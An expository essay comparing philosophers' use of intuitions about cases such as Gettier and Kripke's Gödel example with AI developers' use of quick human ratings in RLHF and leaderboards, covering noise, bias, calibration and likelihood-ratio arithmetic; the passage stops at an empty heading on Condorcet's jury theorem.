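# First-reaction judgements as evidence in philosophy and AI evaluation

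## What is a first-reaction judgement, and who relies on it?

A first-reaction judgement is a verdict that a person gives on a case or an output before reasoning about it deliberately. Philosophers use such verdicts to test theories. They describe an imagined situation, notice how it strikes them, and count that reaction against any theory that implies the opposite. AI developers ask people for similarly quick verdicts on the outputs of language models, and use the answers to train and rank the models.

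Readers of the following story can often give a philosophical verdict on it before they can say why. Wanda walks past a train station, looks at the clock, sees that it reads 4:15 p.m. and concludes that it is 4:15. She does not realise that the clock is broken and has shown 4:15 for the last two days. By coincidence, it really is 4:15 when she looks. Does Wanda know that it is 4:15? Machery, Stich and colleagues (2018), in *Gettier Was Framed!*, put this story to people in four countries and offered two answers, that she knows and that she doesn't.

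In AI, the verdicts come from raters, who score or compare outputs. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 professional annotators read short conversations between a person and a chatbot, each followed by two candidate replies. The annotators chose the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless one in another, and they could also answer "neutral". Choosing the better of two outputs is called pairwise comparison.

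He and colleagues also timed the annotators, who took an average of 57 seconds to reach a verdict in the helpfulness task and 56 seconds in the harmlessness task, excluding idle pauses of more than half a minute. These times include reading, so the decisions themselves were quicker. The annotators then watched a replay of their own session and explained their choices aloud, which took another 4.6 minutes per item for helpfulness and 5.1 for harmlessness, about five times as long as the verdicts. He and colleagues concede that such explanations may partly rationalise a choice rather than record how the annotator made it.

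### Intuition, training and reflection

Philosophers usually call these verdicts intuitions. In the broad sense, a person has an intuition when a case or claim seems true or false to them without conscious inference. Heck gives a similar, minimal description in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition*, treating intuitions as relatively spontaneous responses rather than conclusions reached by argument.

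Beyond that minimum the definition is in dispute. As Pust (2017), in *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to*, explains, some philosophers take intuitions to be beliefs of some kind, while others hold that they are conscious states with a character of their own. Peter van Inwagen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, suggests that some intuitions may be tendencies that make a belief attractive without taking a person all the way to accepting it. The second and third views allow for someone who feels the pull of an answer and rejects it, much as a person who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees one as longer. (There is a further dispute over whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all.)

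A first-reaction judgement is the answer a person gives, so a researcher can count and time it whichever of these views is right. The answer often expresses an intuition, but it may also be a guess or the result of misreading the question.

Lack of training and lack of reflection are separate properties, but people who distrust first reactions sometimes conflate them by describing first reactions as "what ordinary people say". An untutored verdict comes from someone who has not studied the subject. Reflection is a matter of how someone reaches a verdict. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) offer a "thin" definition, on which a judgement is reflective if it results from deliberation that involves attention, focus and mental effort. Reflection in this sense requires no training, and a specialist can still answer in a second. For one of their experiments, they gave members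 of the public the Wanda story, encouraged them to read slowly and think about variations on it, and blocked the answer screen for 40 seconds. These participants were untutored, but the design gave them time and a reason to reflect.

| | Answers at once | Answers after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| **No training in the subject** | Someone who has never studied tax law reads two chatbot answers about it and picks one on sight | A member of the public in the experiment by Kneer and colleagues waits 40 seconds and thinks the Wanda story over |
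| **Training in the subject** | A philosopher who works on knowledge hears a new variant of the Wanda story and answers on the spot | A tax lawyer checks both chatbot answers against the statute before choosing |

Both verdicts in the left-hand column are first-reaction judgements. The annotators whom He and colleagues recruited had experience of annotation and had worked through ten practice items. This made them practised raters, but not experts in the subjects of the conversations.

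Some philosophers ask for more than thin reflection. Antti Kauppinen separates "surface" intuitions from "robust" ones, which are the verdicts that competent and careful users of a concept would reach in suitable conditions. He thinks that finding out robust intuitions takes a dialogue in which the questioner varies the examples and draws out implications. Robust intuitions are close to what other philosophers call considered judgements, which are verdicts that a person holds after reflection, under conditions thought to favour good judgement. Considered judgements are the usual starting point for reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting general principles and verdicts on cases to each other until they fit.

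### The method of cases

The method of cases tests a philosophical theory against verdicts on real or imagined situations. A standard example is the story of Wanda, which Kneer and colleagues trace to Bertrand Russell in 1948. It is used to test the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which says that a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she has good grounds for believing it. Wanda correctly believes that it is 4:15, and her grounds are good because station clocks are normally right and she has no reason to suspect this one. The theory therefore implies that she knows the time. It seems to most philosophers that she does not, because only luck made her belief true. If they are right, the theory is false.

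Stories like this, in which someone has a justified true belief that seems not to be knowledge, are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose short 1963 article made them famous. Much of the later work on knowledge tries to find a further condition that would rule them out. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief covers every such belief, so a single counterexample refutes it if the verdict about that case is correct. A defender can reject the verdict instead of the theory, though few have. Kneer and colleagues name one exception, Crispin Sartwell, who argued in 1992 that knowledge is merely true belief.

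Saul Kripke used the same method on proper names in *Naming and Necessity*, first published in 1972. He argued against descriptivists, who held that speakers associate a description with each name, and that the name refers to whoever fits the description uniquely or best. On Kripke's causal-historical picture, somebody gives the name to a particular person, later speakers pick it up from earlier ones, and it keeps referring to that person even if everything people believe about him is false.

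To separate the two theories Kripke needed a case in which the person who fits the description is not the person at the start of the chain. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, turned his example into a survey question. John has learned in college that Gödel proved an important theorem, the incompleteness of arithmetic, and has heard nothing else about him. Now suppose that Gödel did not prove it. A man called Schmidt, whose body turned up in Vienna in mysterious circumstances many years ago, did the work. His friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit, and the world has believed him ever since. The survey asked whom John is "talking about" when he uses the name, and offered two answers:

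- (A) the true discoverer of the theorem, who in the story is Schmidt
- (B) the man who passed the manuscript off as his own, who in the story is Gödel

Descriptivism implies A, since Schmidt is the one who fits John's only description. The causal-historical view implies B. Kripke considered the suggestion that people who know only this about Gödel are really referring to Schmidt, and answered: "We simply are not." Nearly all philosophers agree with him about the case. (Heck denies that intuition plays any significant role in Kripke's argument, but the example remains the usual illustration of an appeal to one.)

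Philosophers use cases in the same way in ethics, where they ask whether one may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They disagree about what the verdicts are evidence about. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen's *Experimental Philosophy* (2026) reports that some philosophers would draw conclusions only about a word or a concept, such as the ordinary use of "knowledge", while others hope to learn what knowledge itself is.

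Philosophers also collect these verdicts in different ways. Frank Jackson, who thinks the aim is to analyse everyday concepts, believes it is generally enough for philosophers to consult their own intuitions or try a case on their students. Experimental philosophers prefer to survey larger samples under controlled conditions. Sytsma and colleagues mention some of the precautions, such as having students fill in separate questionnaires instead of raising their hands, so that they answer independently, and having someone other than their teacher run the survey.

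### How AI developers use ratings

The main use of raters' verdicts in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to rate highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard procedure in three stages:

1. Raters compare pairs of responses and indicate which they prefer, or sometimes score one response at a time.
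2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these verdicts to predict how people would rate a new output.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn the highest possible scores from the reward model.

The second stage commonly rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each response a score, s. The predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B then depends only on the gap between their scores:

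P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50 per cent. If A is one point ahead, it is about 73 per cent, and if A is two points ahead, about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new outputs without a person judging each one. Whatever the raters tended to favour, for good or bad reasons, can therefore carry over to responses that no person has read.

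Public rankings of models also rely on ratings. On a public-vote leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types in a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them. The site converts the votes into a score for each model and ranks the models by score. Voters choose both the questions and the standard for judging the answers. In a more controlled evaluation, the organisers may give raters a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria for scoring an output.

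The verdict on one Gettier case can count against a whole theory, but a single leaderboard vote is one of many thousands, so AI developers can tolerate a lot of error in individual judgements as long as it is random. They also assume that the rater has a preference for the task to capture, which philosophers do not need to assume. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption, pointing to non-attitudes, where people answer without having an opinion, and constructed preferences, which people form when asked, based on whatever stands out at the time.

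### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

Judgements can go wrong through noise, which is scatter among judgements that should be the same, or through bias, which is error in one direction. Suppose a chatbot's answer deserves 6 points out of 10, and two groups of five raters score it.

| | Scores | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 0 |
| **Group 2** | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | +2 |

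The first group is noisy. Only one of its members gives the right score, but the errors cancel, so the average is exactly right. The second group has much less noise but a bias of two points. Adding more raters like these would not remove the bias, since a thousand of them would still average 8.

How researchers present the material can determine which kind of error they get. An order effect is a change in verdict caused by the order of presentation, and a framing effect is one caused by a switch to equivalent wording. If raters favour whichever reply they read first, and everyone reads the same reply first, that reply gains an unfair advantage. If half of the raters read the replies in the opposite order, this preference mostly cancels out in the average but still adds scatter to the individual ratings. He and colleagues varied the order of the replies between annotators for this reason.

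In measurement theory, a measure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers check reliability mainly in two ways. Test-retest agreement is how often, or how closely, a person's verdicts match when they judge the same item again. Inter-rater agreement is how much different people agree about the same item. By this standard, the second group in the example is the more reliable of the two, even though it is wrong. Philosophers often use "reliable" to mean "usually true", and in that sense the same group is unreliable.

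Ghafouri and colleagues give an example of how a rater can be consistent but measure the wrong thing. Asked which reply is more helpful, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may give the same answers next month. If the developer meant "actionable", only the third person's ratings are valid, and retesting will not reveal that the other two are judging a different quality.

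The survey question about Gödel faces the same kind of objection. It asks whom John is "talking about", which could mean whom the name refers to in his language or whom he has in mind when he uses it. Kripke himself illustrated this distinction with two men who see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. The name "Jones" as they use it refers to Jones, but in a sense they are talking about Smith. Heck argues that a person could choose answer A because they took the question in the second way, without disagreeing with Kripke about what the name refers to.

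The numerical example gave the correct score. Nobody has one for Wanda's case, but most philosophers who argue about it assume that there is a right answer and that people who disagree cannot all be right. Some ratings of AI outputs also have a right answer. If two raters disagree about which reply gives the correct date of a treaty, one of them is mistaken. But if they disagree about which reply is kinder or better written, each may be accurately reporting a preference, and He and colleagues warn against treating that kind of disagreement as noise.

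## Why count an unreflective verdict as evidence at all?

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke counts a claim's intuitive content as very heavy evidence for it, though he notes that some philosophers consider it very inconclusive. He says he does not know what more conclusive evidence anyone could have about anything, "ultimately speaking". He was discussing whether a thing can have some properties necessarily and others by accident, however one describes it. Critics called this a philosopher's notion with no basis in ordinary thought. Kripke replied that anyone can point at Richard Nixon and say that he might have lost the election, and that only a philosopher would object that this depends on how one describes him.

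The words "ultimately speaking" suggest that arguments end in claims that simply strike us as true. A critic can ask for the grounds of each premise, and sooner or later we run out of answers. But this does not explain why a claim that strikes us as true would be more likely to be true. We badly need such an explanation for first reactions, because the person who gives one often cannot cite any reasons. Some philosophers look for it in the experience of a claim's seeming true, and others in the skill that produces the verdict.

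### Seemings and competence

As Bealer describes it in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998), an intuition is an intellectual seeming, a conscious episode in which a claim presents itself as true. One of De Morgan's laws says that if A and B are not both true, then at least one of them is false. On first reading, this may seem neither true nor false. A moment later it simply seems true, and that new state is the intuition. Bealer also believes many mathematical theorems, having seen the proofs, that do not seem to him either true or false. Conversely, it still seems to him that every property picks out a set of exactly the things that have it, although he knows that this principle, the naive comprehension axiom, leads to a contradiction. (Consider the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If it is a member of itself it is not one, and if it is not, it is.)

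Bealer gives his own counterexample to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. A driver passes what look like herds of sheep for miles and believes that there is a sheep in the pasture. The animals are white poodles that look just like sheep from the road, but by chance one real sheep is hidden among them. The driver's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, yet it seems that he does not know there is a sheep in the pasture. Bealer counts the content of this intuition as evidence, much as the content of an observation is evidence in science.

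He explains its value through what it takes to have a concept. On his view, part of fully possessing the concept of knowledge is having intuitions about it that are strongly tied to the truth when one thinks in good enough conditions. But he accepts that this guarantees little in a given case. Single intuitions can be false, as the paradoxes show, and so can a whole theory that one person builds from his intuitions. The tie holds for theories that people work out in conditions that may be beyond any individual, and that humanity approaches, if at all, by cooperating over generations. It therefore lends modest support to a verdict that one person gives in a few seconds.

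A first reaction may not express a seeming. If Bealer asks you which of his hands holds a coin, you may have a hunch that it is the left, but the hunch disappears when he opens his right hand and shows you the coin. A seeming can persist even after you discover that it is false. An answer on a questionnaire could record either a hunch or a seeming. Bealer therefore thought that psychologists' findings about human error told philosophers little about intuitions in his sense. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, points out that defences like this raise a problem for philosophers too. If people can rarely tell a genuine intuition from a mere answer, philosophers cannot be sure which of the two they are relying on.

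Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if something seems true to a person, then that person has some justification for believing it as long as there is no reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) discusses the view under the name "general dogmatism". The principle applies equally to perception, memory and intuition. If a stick in water looks bent, I have some reason to think it is bent until I learn about refraction. Philosophers call such a reason for doubt a defeater, and it can be evidence against the claim or evidence that the source is untrustworthy in the circumstances. On this view, a verdict counts as evidence without needing a track record, and anyone who wants to dismiss it has to supply a defeater. But the principle is permissive enough to give some initial weight to a prejudiced person's suspicions, which also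 seem true to him, although Huemer can say that defeaters are plentiful in such cases.

Ernest Sosa and Kirk Ludwig hold that a verdict gets its value from the ability behind it. In 1998 Sosa described an intuition as a disposition to believe a claim merely on the basis of understanding it. Ludwig defines it as a belief formed solely on the basis of competence with the concepts involved. Someone who has mastered the word "bachelor" needs no survey to say that a married man is not one. A verdict on whether Wanda knows the time when she reads it correctly off a stopped clock may draw on the same kind of mastery of "know". If so, speed alone is no reason to distrust a verdict, since fluent speakers also notice an ungrammatical sentence at once. Ludwig and Antti Kauppinen do, however, want speakers to reflect on philosophical cases.

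It is hard to tell when competence alone has produced a verdict. On some readings, Ludwig's definition makes intuitions infallible, because a belief that comes purely from mastery of consistent concepts leaves no room for error. But a particular verdict may not be an intuition at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people cannot tell by looking inward whether it is, because they have no direct access to the unconscious causes of their beliefs.

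### Do philosophers rest their theories on intuitions?

These accounts all assume that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. Timothy Williamson in 2007, Herman Cappelen in 2012 and Max Deutsch in several works have denied it. Williamson reports that when he considers a Gettier case, he is aware of nothing beyond a conscious inclination to believe the verdict. He also objects to describing the evidence as psychological. In his view, the philosopher's premise is that Wanda does not know the time. If philosophers start instead from the premise that it seems to them that she does not, a sceptic can ask how a fact about their minds could show anything about knowledge. Deutsch similarly holds that Gettier refuted the theory by presenting genuine counterexamples, and that whether anyone finds them intuitive is a separate question for psychology. He and Cappelen support their denial by reading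 famous texts closely and finding arguments where others had seen appeals to intuition.

In Gettier's second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car. But Brown is in Barcelona, "by the sheerest coincidence, and entirely unknown to Smith". So Smith's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but Gettier immediately concludes that Smith does not know it.

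On the usual reading, Gettier describes a situation, including the coincidence, and relies on his readers to see that Smith lacks knowledge. Horvath, who sides with Deutsch and Cappelen, reads the same words as a brief argument that Smith does not know, because his belief is true by coincidence and a belief that is true by coincidence is not knowledge. He adds that nothing in Gettier's paper clearly suggests that readers should accept the verdict because it is intuitive. The passage is compatible with both readings, because Gettier does not mention intuition there or state a general principle about coincidence.

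Even if Horvath is right about the passage, the argument still needs the premise that coincidence excludes knowledge, and a reader may ask why that premise is true. Several defenders of intuition, including David Chalmers, reply that such premises often have no obvious source except intuition. Horvath thinks this concedes the main point, because the verdict on Smith then rests on a premise and not directly on an intuition about him. He also says that nobody has traced these chains of argument carefully enough to show that they end in intuitions. It is fair to ask for that, but it is hard to see what could support the premise about coincidence except that it seems true or that it fits our verdicts on people like Smith and Wanda.

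Surveys and experiments have not settled the matter. Horvath cites a survey in which fewer than 30 per cent of philosophers agreed that intuitions are essential to justification in philosophical methods, though he doubts that philosophers reliably describe their own practice. He also describes an experiment by Tomasz Wysocki, who gave people a stopped-clock story with an argument for or against saying that the character knows the time. Neither argument had a significant effect on their verdicts. This may mean that philosophers' arguments for such verdicts are rationalisations, but one null result on one story is weak evidence for that.

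Nevin Climenhaga argues from philosophers' habits, at length in 2018 and again in *Is it right to use intuition as evidence?* (2019), a short piece for Oxford University Press. In his example, Dr Smith is a wartime medic with five soldiers who will die without organ transplants. A sixth soldier comes in with a toothache. Smith anaesthetises him, cuts out his organs and gives them to the other five, and no one finds out. Climenhaga has the intuition that this is wrong and concludes that morality does not always require us to bring about the best outcome.

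A philosopher who thinks that morality does require this will usually try to explain the verdict away rather than just deny it. She might say that Smith acted rightly, but that in most similar cases killing patients for their organs would have terrible consequences, for instance because people would stop going to the doctor, and that Climenhaga is confusing Smith's case with those. Such an explanation is called an error theory. Climenhaga argues that nobody would need an error theory unless the intuition would otherwise count as evidence. Andow (2021) likewise argues that parts of philosophical practice are much easier to explain if philosophers use intuitions as evidence.

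Climenhaga (2018) adds that philosophers become more confident in rejecting a theory when they have several counterexamples of different kinds. If their evidence were the fact that Smith acted wrongly, one counterexample would be enough, because a single exception refutes a theory about all actions. Further counterexamples help only if any one verdict might be mistaken, and diverse ones help more because a single confusion is less likely to explain them all. This argument seems stronger than the one about error theories, because people also explain why a common mistake in arithmetic is tempting without supposing that the temptation was evidence.

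Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity. "Intuitions are evidence" can mean that the experience of something seeming true is evidence, or that the content of the intuition is. Bealer explicitly means the content, and Williamson accepts facts about cases as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view is best understood as saying that having an intuition justifies a person in believing its content, which she can then use as a premise. Gettier could therefore rely on having an intuition without mentioning it. The ambiguity hardly arises with AI ratings, because a reward model learns from a rater's choice of one reply over another, whatever her reasons were.

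### Cummins's calibration objection

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, accepts that philosophers treat intuitions as data, but objects that nobody has checked whether intuition is an accurate instrument. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins says the proper response was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape, distance and colour and see what distortions it introduced.

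Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out what Cummins would require of a comparable test for intuitions. The tester needs a list of correct answers about a subject such as knowledge or justice. The answers must not come from intuition, or from any other source that itself needs calibrating. They must also cover some disputed cases, since the test would be pointless without them. Cummins thinks only a well-developed theory of the subject could supply such a list. But anyone who had a finished theory of knowledge could use it to decide Wanda's case and would not need the intuition. Philosophers can therefore calibrate intuition only once they no longer need it, and until then, he concludes, they should have no faith in it. He suspects that intuitions come from tacit theories that are very likely to be inaccurate. If so, a philosopher who tests a theory against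 her intuitions may only be comparing it with a worse theory that she does not know she holds.

Perception would fail the same test. In Irikefe's example, an eye specialist asks you to read a chart and says your sight is normal, but she knows what is on the chart by looking at it. If somebody has tested her eyes too, that person relied on his own. Brian Weatherson has suggested that perception is different because people can check sight against touch, whereas it is hard to see how one kind of intuition could check another. Irikefe answers that nobody has calibrated touch by Cummins's standard either. Memory would also fail, because a diary can confirm what you remember only if you remember what the words mean.

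Users could not fully test even the telescope. Edouard Machery, quoted by Irikefe, points out that they could calibrate it against towers on earth but not against lunar mountains and craters, and that opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this limitation.

These examples show that we can't dismiss a source as worthless just because nothing independent has certified it, since we would then have to dismiss perception too. But they don't show that intuition is as good a source as perception, because most philosophical intuitions are harder to check. When sight misleads us, touch, instruments or a failed prediction will often reveal the error. When sources that could have disagreed agree, that is some evidence that they work, even if nobody certified them in advance. Most philosophical intuitions can't be checked against other senses or instruments in this way, since nobody can see or hear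 whether an imagined person has knowledge. Philosophers can compare their intuitions with each other and with other people's, but this wouldn't reveal a bias that everyone shares.

Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues therefore ask for a weaker test, which they call extrapolative calibration. We check an instrument where we can, then extend our trust to other targets, as Galileo did when he checked his telescope on towers and then turned it on the moon. They think intuition might pass such a test one day, but that philosophers do not yet have a fruitful way to run it. Irikefe believes philosophers can already meet this version of the challenge.

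Another problem for Cummins is his premise that a person may rely on a source only if she has independent reason to think it reliable. No observation establishes this premise. It is plausible because it matches what we think about particular cases, such as the foolishness of trusting a crystal ball with no record of success. But our verdict about the crystal ball is an intuition about justification, which is the kind of evidence Cummins wants to discard.

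Bealer made a more general version of this point in *The incoherence of empiricism* (1992). Radical empiricists hold that only experiences and observations are evidence. Bealer argues that this view undermines itself, because empiricists need the intuitions they refuse to count for their starting points, their norms for accepting beliefs and their use of terms such as "justified".

This means that nobody could reasonably come to believe Cummins's conclusion in this way, though it does not prove the conclusion false. Defenders of intuition cannot offer independent support for their position either. Huemer's principle is attractive because it agrees with our verdicts about who is justified in believing what, so anyone who uses it to defend intuition is already relying on intuition, which looks circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a defence of any basic source of evidence,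 including perception and memory, is circular in some way. If all such circularity is vicious, the result is scepticism about everything.

A narrower sceptic can avoid the problem by keeping general principles about evidence and everyday verdicts about who knows what, and distrusting only certain verdicts, such as those on far-fetched cases. Williamson has warned that doubts about philosophers' cases could spread to ordinary judgements and end in what he calls "judgment skepticism". Horvath thinks the sceptic might limit these doubts to verdicts that philosophers use in particular ways, for instance to show what is possible or necessary. She needs evidence against those verdicts in particular, such as experiments in which they change with something irrelevant.

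### What a verdict can be evidence of

The comparison with a telescope assumes that the fact already exists and that the verdict either detects it or fails to. Some verdicts are like that. If a person tastes a wine and says it is from 2015, her verdict is an indicator of an independent fact, and the bottler's records can prove her wrong. If she says she likes it, she is reporting her own attitude. And when the audience at a film festival votes for the audience prize, the votes determine the winner rather than detect it.

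| What the verdict is | What counts as an error | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator of an independent fact | A false verdict, even if everyone gives it | Find another way of getting at the fact |
| A report of the speaker's concept or attitude | A verdict that misstates what she thinks or feels | Look at her other verdicts and her behaviour |
| Part of what makes the answer right | A verdict given in the wrong conditions, or by someone whose verdict does not count | Look at who gave it and how |

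Some philosophers want to know what knowledge itself is, and they treat the verdict on Wanda as an indicator of it. On this view almost everyone could be mistaken about her, as almost everyone once was about whether the sun goes round the earth. Others study the ordinary concept of knowledge, and they treat the verdict as a report of the speaker's concept. On that view people who say that Wanda does know the time may not be mistaken, because they may have a different concept. Sosa has used this possibility to explain why people disagree in surveys. Horvath objects that disagreement about a few imagined cases is a poor reason to conclude that people have different concepts, since some of them may have misapplied a shared one.

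Treating verdicts as reports would greatly weaken Cummins's objection, since researchers can observe how a person uses "know" on other occasions. But Earlenbaugh and Molyneux, in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, complain that it poorly describes what philosophers take themselves to be doing, since many of them are asking about the world outside their minds. On an intermediate position, the way competent speakers apply "know" helps to determine what the word means. One speaker can then be wrong because she departs from the general pattern, but it is doubtful whether all competent speakers could be wrong about ordinary cases.

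Moral verdicts divide philosophers more deeply. Climenhaga suggests that, if no error theory is available, the best explanation of his intuition about Dr Smith is a moral sense that picks up the wrongness of the act. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts are not needed to explain such intuitions. To explain what a physicist observes, one has to assume something about the physical world. To explain why someone condemns a surgeon who kills one patient to save five, one can point to that person's psychology and upbringing, and it makes no difference whether the act really is wrong. If Harman is right, a philosopher who tests a moral theory against her intuitions is testing it against her own moral sensibility. She can still misdescribe that sensibility, or react in a way that clashes with attitudes she holds more firmly, but she has not shown that her theory fits any moral fact beyond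 it. (Critics reply that if we could believe only what helps to explain our experiences, we could not believe that rule itself.)

A moral verdict might also be part of what makes the answer right. Some philosophers hold that an act is wrong if informed and impartial people would condemn it. On that view, a reaction can help determine whether an act is wrong, but only if the person reacting is informed and impartial. Someone who condemns Dr Smith because she dislikes doctors has made an error, even if others would condemn him for better reasons. The view therefore gives little authority to what Lenman calls "raw and untutored gut reactions", which he contrasts with considered judgements.

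Ratings of factual accuracy are indicators, and a developer who can check some of them independently can avoid Cummins's dilemma. The developer can look up the answers to a hundred questions, see how often the raters are right, and then use the same raters on thousands of questions that nobody has looked up. Calibration does not make the raters redundant, because it does not require a complete list of answers. The two sets of questions must be similar, however, since people who do well on treaty dates may do badly on drug interactions.

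If a developer asks a rater which of two poems she likes better, nobody can correct the rater's answer by studying the poems. She can still misread a poem, press the wrong button or guess what other people would like. If she had no preference until she was asked, her choice does not report an existing one. It is then closer to a vote, because choosing is part of how she comes to prefer one poem. Developers often use such choices to predict what other people will enjoy. For that purpose her answer is an indicator, and it can be wrong about other readers even when she was right about herself.

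A request to choose the "better" reply can mix these roles. Suppose a rater picks a charming reply with a wrong date over a dull one with the right date. Her choice may rest on a factual error if she missed the mistake, but it may accurately report her preference if she noticed the mistake and did not mind. The developer's data will contain the same entry in both cases.

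## How is the weight of a noisy verdict calculated?

A verdict can be evidence even if the person who gives it is often wrong, and probability theory offers a way to measure how much it counts. Take the claim that Wanda does not know the time, and someone who says that she doesn't. The weight of this verdict is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the verdict is if the claim is true than if it is false:

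likelihood ratio = P(verdict, if the claim is true) / P(verdict, if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 gives the verdict no weight, because the person was equally likely to give it whether or not the claim was true. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. We multiply our earlier odds on the claim by the ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose a judge is right 67 per cent of the time, whether the claim in front of her is true or false. That is about how often the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) correctly picked which of two AI-written legal documents was intended to be better. She calls 67 per cent of true claims true, and 33 per cent of false ones, so she is about twice as likely (0.67/0.33) to call a claim true if it is true than if it is false. If we thought the claim as likely to be true as false, her saying it is true raises its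 probability from 50 to 67 per cent. If we had given it only a 10 per cent chance, the probability rises to 18 per cent.

The calculation needs the judge's separate records on true and false claims, because overall accuracy can hide a difference between them. A generous judge might say "she knows" in 95 per cent of the cases where the character does know and in 61 per cent of the cases where the character doesn't. If the two kinds of case are equally common, this judge is right 67 per cent of the time. The judge's "she knows" has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.61, about 1.6, because the judge says it so readily. The judge's rarer "she doesn't know" has a ratio of 0.39/0.05, about 7.8.

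### Ten judges

If ten judges assess the same claim independently, and each is right 67 per cent of the time on true and false claims alike, we can multiply their ratios. Each vote for the claim multiplies the odds by 2.03 and each vote against divides them by 2.03. If seven judges say the claim is true and three say it is false, the three votes against cancel three of the votes for, leaving four. The combined ratio is 2.03⁴, or about 17, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 94 per cent.

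Independence means that, given whether the claim is true, one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. People seldom judge like that, because they read the same wording and fall for the same misleading details. Suppose that the correlation between any two judges' errors averages 0.2, where 0 is what independent judges would show and 1 means that they always go wrong together. Statisticians then work out an effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges whose average would scatter as much as the average of the real group:

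effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6. We can roughly discount their vote by shrinking the four-vote majority in the same proportion, to 1.43 votes, and 2.03 to the power 1.43 is about 2.75. Together, the ten judges then provide only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone, raising a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent.

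Adding judges hardly helps. The effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 here, and never exceeds it. This is what happens if larger groups split in the same proportion:

| Judges, split 70–30 | Effective number | Ratio if independent | Ratio after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 3.6 | 17 | 2.75 |
| **100** | 4.8 | about 2 trillion | 3.9 |
| **1,000** | 4.98 | about 10¹²³ | 4.1 |

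The discount is a heuristic. The effective number is exact for the scatter of an average, but the average correlation does not determine how probable a seven-to-three split is. Ten judges might all copy one person's verdict on a fifth of the questions and judge independently on the rest. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.2, but a split vote would prove that they had not copied on that question, so the full ratio of 17 would apply. Another ten judges might never copy but find some questions misleading, so that each is right 77.5 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the questions and only 25 per cent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy would still be 67 per cent and the correlation would again be 0.2, but the exact ratio for a seven-to-three split would be about 3.6. To calculate the ratio more accurately than the heuristic does, we would need to know why the judges'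 errors are correlated.

### Why averaging leaves bias behind

For scores on a scale, there is a formula that separates noise from bias. Suppose that n raters score an answer independently. Their scores scatter with the same variance around a value that differs from the correct score by a fixed bias. Over many repetitions, the error of their average, squared, comes to:

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

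The error of the average of n verdicts is the bias plus a chance deviation. The square of this error is, on average, the squared bias plus variance/n, because the product of the bias and the deviation averages zero. Only the variance/n term shrinks as n grows.

In the earlier example of two groups of raters, Group 1 had no bias and a variance of 2, while Group 2 had a bias of 2 points and a variance of only 0.4. If we treat these figures as typical of a larger supply of similar raters, the mean squared errors are:

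| Raters averaged | Group 1 (noisy) | Group 2 (biased) |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 4.4 |
| **5** | 0.4 | 4.08 |
| **1,000** | 0.002 | 4.0004 |

Group 2's mean squared error is about twice Group 1's with one rater from each group, and about two thousand times as large with a thousand from each. If the raters' errors are correlated, the effective number of raters replaces n. At a correlation of 0.2, Group 1's mean squared error cannot fall below 2/5 = 0.4, the error that five independent raters would have.

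Beckstead (2013) illustrates the difference between random and systematic error with two compasses. The first wavers by up to 90 degrees but is as likely to err to the left as to the right, so anyone who watches it for long enough can work out where north is. The second is the same compass after someone has taken a single reading from it and reset it to waver around that reading. It is still better than nothing, because the single reading was probably in roughly the right direction, but watching it for longer only shows more exactly where it was set. An observer who can't subtract the error in that setting, because they don't know its size, should count a hundred readings as far fewer than a hundred.

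### Condorcet's jury theorem

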